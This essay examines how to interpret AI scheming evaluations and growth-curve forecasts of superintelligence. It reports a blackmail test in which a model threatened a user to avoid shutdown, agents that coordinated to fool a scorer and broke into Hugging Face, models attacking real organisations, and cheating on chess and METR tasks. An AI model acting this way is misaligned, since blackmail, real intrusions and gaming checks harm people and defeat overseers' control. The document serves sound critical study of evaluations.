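Describing a system as having goals is most useful when the system reaches the same result in different ways as circumstances change. A hiker going downhill will walk round a wall, but a ball rolling downhill will stop at it, so it is less useful to say that the ball wants to reach the bottom. The description should also predict more than a simpler one would. "The thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees" adds nothing to "the thermostat turns on the heating below 20 degrees". For a language model, the simpler description is often that it does what the prompt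 suggests.

One successful prediction about a machine's behavior does not justify attributing a whole personality to it. For example, a program that plays as if it wants to win will not necessarily act as if it wants revenge when it loses.

### Human patterns in human text

Eden wrote in 2016 that "we can safely ignore the assumption" that AI systems will spontaneously develop human traits. He meant emotions and needs that appear from nowhere, and he was probably right that they won't. But developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and models can pick up human patterns from it.

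Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that people deceive each other and scheme for money and power, that the training data describe how, and that models may copy and generalise these strategies. A model that writes a threat where a character in a thriller would may not fear death, but its victim still receives the threat. The same data also contain many apologies, acts of generosity and kept promises, and developers use further training to favour some patterns over others. Training on human text is therefore a reason to expect some human-like behaviour, but not to expect mostly cruelty or mostly kindness.

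Eden's own argument that a superintelligence might be indifferent to us also relies on human behaviour. He writes that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that they hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. He adds that the wider the gap in intelligence, the greater the indifference. But people treat dogs far better than pigs, though dogs are not obviously cleverer. His examples do show that great harm doesn't require hatred, but we can't infer from them how a machine would treat beings less intelligent than itself.

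### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers have run experiments to test whether AI models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The press and many scientists were enthralled. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for, and that Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a repetitive demand for an orange.

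Summerfield and colleagues criticize the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language. One widely repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model couldn't browse the web.

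The lack of controls in these studies is a more serious problem. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. In other studies, models given two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut themselves down, sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a harmless conflict. A model that wavers between recommending two desserts is behaving similarly, but nobody would consider it dangerous.

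They accept that OpenAI's o3 model often tried to cheat in a study of chess, since it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But they object that the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as cheating, though these might just have been bad moves.

Several of the researchers replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, complained that the criticism grouped his work with weaker studies, although the critics had credited his paper with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reader might think. Summerfield and colleagues say much the same, and add that they want better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

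A deeper disagreement is over whether words such as "pretending" suit a model at all. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that they do, because a model can take on any role, much as an actor can play a gangster without being one. One reply is that even if the comparison holds, a company that sells an AI assistant sells one particular role, so its customers need to know what that role tends to do, whatever lies behind it. Deception is also hard to define without saying that the deceiver represents one thing as true and tries to make someone else accept another. Under Dennett's stance, researchers can use such words only if the words predict what the model does in new situations better than "it followed the prompt" does.

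### A blackmail test reaches Congress

The most famous of these experiments is Anthropic's blackmail test of 2025. The researchers gave each model access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer the team had set out to create a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". When a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane, and they kept closing off options until blackmail was the best way to keep running. Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted its replacement. His colleague Evan Hubinger said their discussion of the work makes its artificial nature extremely clear, but headlines such as "AI system resorts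 to blackmail if told it will be removed" did not make this clear.

The test soon came up in Congress, at the hearing where Krishnamoorthi played his film clip. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Zvi describes this as a test scenario, and nothing in his account suggests that Dunn thought Claude had threatened a real engineer, so the exchange is not a clear example of a legislator mistaking a laboratory result for a real event.

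A test in which Claude blackmailed someone does not show that it is likely to blackmail its users. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80 per cent of runs of such a scenario, and a comparable situation arises in one real conversation in 100 million. The test would then overstate the risk in an average conversation by a factor of 100 million. But if people held a billion conversations with the model every week, there would still be about eight blackmail attempts a week. Nobody knows the true frequency, and the experiment was not designed to measure it. The experiment can, however, refute a company's claim that its model would never blackmail anyone.

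David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, made the opposite mistake. Transformer reports that he welcomed the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues as proof that tests for scheming rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Flaws in the tests weaken the evidence that models scheme, but they are not evidence that models don't.

### Three readings of the Hugging Face attack

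In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software when some of them broke into a real company, Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most about 6 per cent of the total, though many of the others may never have found it. This answers part of the complaint about anecdotes, because the investigators counted what the agents did. It also answers the complaint about contrived stories, because nobody had scripted the attack.

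Some accounts describe the agents as a society. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) highlights agents that spoke of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", and quotes a METR employee not involved in the report who called them a "mini-society of AIs". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She may be right to be alarmed, but the percentage is hard to interpret. "Sacrifice" also suggests a soldier's death, but the agents risked failing their own test. The behaviour still matters, because an agent that gives up its own score to help others can't be pursuing only its own score.

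The investigators' report is more restrained about motives. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have seen no reason for an attack. The intentional stance is useful in cases like this, because the attack makes sense only given what the agents "believed".

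Those beliefs are inferred from what the agents wrote while working, and researchers disagree about how well such text reflects the process that produces a model's actions. The investigators had to use AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk as calling this AI analysis "very credulous" and reports him saying that the agents' reasoning often swayed it.

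Other critics blame the test. The Dossier argues that every such incident examined publicly was caused by a badly secured test environment "and not a conscious SI system", where SI stands for Trump's term "super intelligence". It accuses "doomers" of inventing a Frankenstein's monster, which the European Parliament also mentioned at the start of its 2017 resolution on robotics. The critics have a point about the circumstances, since the agents were assigned to break into things and some had been set tasks that nobody could complete. But bad security and consciousness are not the only possible explanations. Weak security explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried to.

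Each reading supports a different policy, and different evidence would count in its favour:

| Reading | Policy it supports | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents formed a group with aims of its own | Powers to halt development or shut systems down | Agents help each other even when this cannot improve any agent's score |
| The agents pursued a passing score by any available means | Independent inquiries into causes, and changes to training | Agents cheat in many kinds of test, and do so less after developers change the training |
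| The test was badly set up | Better access controls and ordinary engineering | Agents stop trying to cheat when tasks are possible and the rules are clear |

To find out which reading is right, investigators need to count escape attempts rather than escapes, because a perfectly sealed environment prevents escapes whatever the agents are trying to do.

There is already some evidence against blaming this one test. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents also cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one on a protein database and one on a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, said this suggests that the problem has deeper causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR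 wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would help to distinguish between the first two interpretations in the table.

Legislators have already proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would let the US Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, told The Indian Express that companies should have to report incidents like this one. A duty to report makes sense on all three readings, because engineers need to know about faulty tests and regulators need to know about dangerous models. A power to halt development is harder to justify if the only problem is a faulty test. Experiments on framing can show whether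 policymakers respond more strongly to "rogue" than to "misconfigured", but they can't show which word is accurate.

### Did the model fool itself?

Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests, and some members of Congress were careful to describe the context. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, they noted that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, that the models had been told they had no internet access, and that they ran without the usual safeguards. The members also asked what was known about "the objective of each model". This is a reasonable question if the answer is a pattern of behaviour that engineers can test, rather than an admission of motive.

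The follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office goes further, describing Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion". It quotes Anthropic's statement that the model "correctly identified" that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack "if its environment were real", but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The model never abandoned the correct conclusion, which was conditional, but it was wrong about whether the environment was real.

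The model may have been honestly mistaken, since it had been told that it was offline. Or it may have tended to adopt whichever belief allowed it to finish the task, which we would call rationalisation in a person. Researchers could tell the difference by giving a model the same clues about its surroundings many times in a sealed environment, varying only whether the attack would help with its task. If it concluded 30 per cent of the time in both cases that it was in a simulation, it would be bad at judging the evidence, and clearer labels might be enough. If the figure rose to 80 per cent when the attack was useful, clearer labels would probably not be enough, and its developers would need to change how they trained it.

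## Growth curves mistaken for forecasts

People who put a date on superintelligence usually start from a chart, and their argument often takes this form:

1. A formula has matched the data closely for a long time.
2. The same formula gives an enormous or infinite value on a certain date.
3. Therefore the quantity will become enormous or infinite around that date.

Treating a growth curve as a forecast assumes that whatever caused the growth will keep working in the same way. Suppose a girl grows 6 centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten. A straight line through her measurements is a fitted curve, which only describes the data. "If she keeps growing at this rate, she will be about 2.6 metres tall at 30" is a conditional projection, and it is true. "She will be 2.6 metres tall at 30" is a forecast. Nobody would make this forecast, because everyone knows that children stop growing.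 People know much less about when a technology will stop improving, so they more easily forget the "if".

### Three kinds of growth

In the formulas below, *N* is the quantity that grows, *t* is time and d*N*/d*t* is the speed of growth.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, *r*:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

The doubling time is always about 0.69/*r*, so something that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles roughly every ten years.

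In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level reached. The simplest case, with a constant *C*, is:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*, which gives *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*)

The formula reaches infinity at date *T*, and each doubling takes half the time that remains. If *T* is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, *K*:

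d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

When *N* is 1 per cent of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so the logistic growth rate is 99 per cent of the exponential rate. At half the ceiling, it is 50 per cent of the exponential rate. The next table compares two quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
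| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

For five years the two curves differ by no more than 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Better statistics on those early years would hardly help to locate the ceiling, which requires finding out what limits the growth.

In a finite world, every exponential probably does turn out to be an S-curve, as sceptics say, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when the curve will bend. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others assumed that human population followed a logistic curve and predicted one ceiling after another, all of which population passed. A more recent model, in *Footprints to singularity*, predicted that population would peak between 2018 and 2023 at 7.2 to 7.6 billion. By 2023 the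 actual population had passed 8 billion and was still rising.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about people rather than machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive, and its percentage growth rate might rise with its size. They fitted a formula based on this idea:

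*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The formula reaches infinity in November 2026. It missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average, which is impressive for two thousand years of data. Its later record is more mixed:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
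| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many projections by professional demographers, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists articles from those years that checked the formula, including his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

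These checks compared totals, which hid the change in the growth rate. The formula implied population growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 3 per cent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 per cent by 1994, half the formula's rate, even though the formula's total for that year was almost exactly right. The total still matched because population had started slightly above the curve and grown faster than the formula for some years, and the slower growth that followed took decades to cancel that lead. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of the formula's publication.

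### Why it fitted and then failed

Population growth sped up mainly because fewer people died young, not because women had more children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the fall in early deaths to medicine, hygiene and better food production. As more children survived, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The formula had no separate terms for births and deaths, so it could not represent this change.

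According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that the mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. Newer data in Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) support his argument. Population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, and Yakovenko attributes the start of this growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. When the curve is refitted to those three centuries, it reaches infinity in 2030.

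Yakovenko then forecasts that world population will peak in 2030 at about 8.2 billion. But population had roughly reached that figure by 2025 and was still growing by tens of millions a year. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths separately, expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko's curve also fits past data very well, but that is a poor reason to prefer its forecast.

As further evidence that their formula was reliable, von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the growth had been regular for a long time, but not that it would stay regular after the last data point. The formula also fails for the distant past. They cheerfully admitted that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is long before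 the universe began.

### How literally they meant it

According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on the date given "if it grows as it has grown" for the past two thousand years. The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, Time's report on the paper, listed further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply.

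Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed averting the disaster with a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, so the projection's condition was not met and the projection was never refuted. Read as a forecast, it overestimated the 2025 population by about 88 billion people.

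But they sometimes wrote as if they were forecasting. They claimed that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and said with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" only in 1962, two years after the original paper and after critics had written to the journal.

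Newspapers revived the story in the autumn of 2026, and some got the mathematics wrong. Origo writes that von Foerster expected population to grow "exponentially" to infinity, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. If population had grown exponentially at its 1960 rate of roughly 2 per cent a year, it would have reached about 11 billion by 2025, which would have been a serious but survivable problem.

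### Pesticides and abortion law

People may also have used the equation in political arguments. HeadTopics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026) gives two examples. In 1963, a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. In a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971, someone cited the equation to argue that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

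HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and it names neither the witness nor the case. Both reports remain unconfirmed without the committee's minutes or the court filings. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the prediction changed a decision, only that advocates used it. It is also unclear whether the Canadian witness cited the equation or only the general fear of overpopulation.

The pesticide argument is that farmers need chemicals to grow enough food for a soaring population. But the 1960 projection assumes that food supply keeps up. If farmers could not grow enough, population would not follow the curve, so the witness could not use the curve to show how much food they would need. The abortion argument is closer to what von Foerster and his colleagues recommended, but it doesn't depend on their formula. Anyone who thought the population was growing too fast could have made that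 argument with an ordinary census.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil applies similar reasoning to technology in his law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technology improves exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises, because each generation of tools helps people make the next. He expects any single technology to follow an S-curve, but as it nears its limits, he expects another to take over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, so that the combined curve keeps rising.

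This is a reasonable answer to sceptics who point to S-curves, but it works only if a successor technology is ready each time one levels off. Five successful replacements in computing are some evidence that a sixth will come, but they can't show that it will arrive on schedule.

Kurzweil also drew a chart from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between major events become steadily shorter. Much of the data came from lists compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. Modis objected that the choice of milestones is subjective and that a logistic curve fits them about as well as an exponential one. If the curve is logistic, the pace of change is near its peak and will slow down.

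The choice of milestones could create the whole pattern. If important events have always happened at a constant rate, but an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age, the list will contain as many events from 10 to 20 years ago as from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. The gaps between listed events will shrink smoothly towards the date the list was made, so a chart drawn the same way in 1500 would have converged on 1500.

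Kurzweil's figures for computing power are good evidence about computers, because measuring calculations per second does not require anyone to decide what counts as a milestone. The chart of milestones does require that judgment, so it is much weaker evidence, yet it seems to be his basis for extending the law of accelerating returns to everything else.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus took a more useful approach and asked what the economy would look like if a singularity were on its way. Growth in computing can accelerate the whole economy only if computing becomes a large part of it. A sector that makes up 2 per cent of the economy and grows by 30 per cent a year adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If its share rises to 60 per cent, it adds 18 points. But if people spend a smaller share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, computing adds less to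 growth each year.

The outcome depends on how easily information can replace other things, such as labour and ordinary goods. Nordhaus derived several tests from this, including whether productivity growth is accelerating, capital's share of income is rising, and computers and software make up a growing share of capital. In his study, published as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021, most of the tests came out negative. The trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that it would take something like a century to arrive.

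His data came from before the present AI systems, so his results are weak evidence about 2026. His estimate of a century is also an extrapolation, with the same weakness as Kurzweil's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives which suggests that the economy has yet to change much. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

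Economic tests may also give a warning too late. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities alone could accelerate AI research for some time with little effect on Nordhaus's statistics.

### The equation for self-improvement

A model of Good's intelligence explosion has the same form as the doomsday equation. If *I* is the level of machine intelligence and *c* is a constant, then:

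d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^(1+*k*)

Willms (2010) writes the population equation in this form in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, with *k* at about 1. If *k* is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as intelligence does, and the formula reaches infinity after 1/(*c* × *k* × *I*₀^*k*) years, where *I*₀ is the starting level. If *k* is zero, growth is exponential. If *k* is below zero, intelligence keeps rising but the percentage growth rate falls. The table starts from an intelligence of 1 that initially grows by about 10 per cent a year.

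| *k* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.00 | infinite | – |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 4.00 | infinite |
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| −0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.00 |

After one year, nobody could tell these cases apart. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that versions of such models that move in separate steps, as real systems usually do, have no singularity. These versions can still reach very large numbers.

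Good gave a reason to believe the feedback exists, since machines that design machines put intelligence on both sides of the equation. He gave no reason to believe that *k* is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it might not if new ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

The shape of the growth curve depends on how people measure intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by roughly the same number of points each year, so progress on that scale is roughly linear. If each point represents a fixed percentage gain in usefulness, the same progress is exponential when measured by usefulness. The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker specifies a scale.

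### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on the premise that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 20 per cent more intelligent than the last, ten generations multiply intelligence by about six.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. If each generation takes the same time to build, exact proportionality gives *k* = 0, which is exponential growth rather than runaway growth. He also sees little reason to accept the premise. Ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. By one well-known estimate, maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early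 1970s. Any step that AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest, and chips and electricity are limited. In games such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in playing strength. He argues that such an ambitious hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given.

Defenders have a good reply on exponential growth. The premise doesn't specify how long a generation takes, and if each generation takes less time than the one before, as in the speed explosion, growth is faster than exponential. But this reply adds a second premise, that generations keep getting shorter, which slow steps such as chip manufacture could make false.

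The objection about ideas is stronger, but it depends on where the researchers come from. Chip makers had to hire more people, and the supply of engineers doesn't grow when chips improve. If AI systems do the research, better AI also means more and better researchers. For the feedback to continue, research effort must still grow fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Population growth slowed because richer families didn't use their extra income to have more children, but an AI company can spend its extra revenue on more chips. That makes the feedback more likely to persist, at least while the company can buy enough chips and power.

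Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is also fair, but accelerating growth isn't unprecedented. By Yakovenko's figures, human population grew hyperbolically for three centuries. It rose about tenfold in that time, while many accounts of an intelligence explosion involve growth by a factor of thousands. A brief acceleration could still matter a great deal if it started near human level. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's objections can still expect superintelligence, because slow growth may also produce it.

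### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists whose lead author works at METR, try to measure this feedback. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, with people and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself, which corresponds to *k* > 0 in the equation above.

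Their condition for this multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the link from efficiency to capability, because multiplying computing power by about 2.7 has added about 6.5 points on the Epoch index, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. With these values, the condition holds only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

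The best available estimate is that each point corresponds to a gain of about 9 per cent in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their March survey, which is 9 per cent a point compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

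Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely an overestimate, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not increase when staff become more productive.

But the estimate is an average, so it could mask a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it now finds them much more useful.

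Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. On these figures, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. If that value lasted, growth in staff and research computing would, in the same model, eventually produce progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). A legislator who hears that there is "no self-sustaining acceleration" could wrongly conclude that AI has no effect on the pace of AI research.

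Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion either. If AI can improve only one of two processes that training requires, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls, by analogy with Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency. Some better algorithms may help only at larger scale, in which case progress would still have to wait for more computing power. Local opposition may slow the growth in computing power, since it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

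In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and skilled forecasters 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Better estimates need data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Governments could require these figures without first deciding whether a singularity is near.

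## Extrapolating AI progress, and dismissing the extrapolations

The best-known growth curve in AI is the chart of "time horizons" published by METR, a non-profit. AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with it. Some people say it is holding up the global stock market, which The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls perhaps only a slight exaggeration. Enthusiasts extend the line to predict when AI will do a month's work, or a year's, and sceptics reply that no such line goes on forever, but both arguments are incomplete.

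### What a time horizon measures

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has the AI system attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

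chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, not to how long the system can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Doing many short tasks in a row does not lengthen a system's horizon, because a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

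It is also a mistake to treat the horizon as the length of work that AI does reliably. The writer Dror Poleg makes it in a caption to the chart, just after explaining that the chart uses a 50 per cent success rate. If *β* is 0.6, a system with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of about one hour at 80 per cent. METR (2026) estimated a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent and little more than one hour at 80 per cent. A project with five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time if nobody corrected the errors.

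The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, asks for results at 95 or 99 per cent reliability. The request is reasonable, since many employers need that level, but nobody can yet meet it. METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50 and 80 per cent, but this is also an extrapolation.

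Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling refers to the length of certain tasks that AI can handle. Handling tasks twice as long doesn't automatically let a company halve its staff, because the AI's failures may become harder to find and repair.

### How the choice of years changes the answer

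The growth rate depends on which models go into the calculation. In January 2026 METR (2026) published three doubling times, for models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. It also put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A projection two years ahead is then:

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(730 / doubling time in days)

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Date of a 167-hour horizon (one working month) |
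|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

The longest projected horizon is 23 times the shortest, but the dates in the last column are less than 18 months apart. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of years than a forecast of how long the horizon will be in a given year.

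The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Combining the low figure with the slow trend gives 37 hours in November 2027, and the high figure with the fast trend gives about 3,700 hours.

Better statistics can't settle which years of data to use. Developers have recently relied much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The recent data are the better guide if this has permanently raised the pace of progress, but the longer record is better if it was a one-off gain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

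Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The slow trend implied a time horizon of about 7 hours by then and the fast one about 9, so METR's estimate of 12 looked like a further acceleration. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the result fits both trends and can't be used to choose between them.

### Off the end of the scale

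METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To find a system's limit, it needs tasks that the system fails, and it had few that were long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. A few tasks can therefore change the result greatly. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7.

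Cheating creates a further problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
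| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Someone could compare the 11.3 hours with the 12 for Opus 4.6 to argue that progress had stopped, or quote the 270 to argue that it was exploding. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

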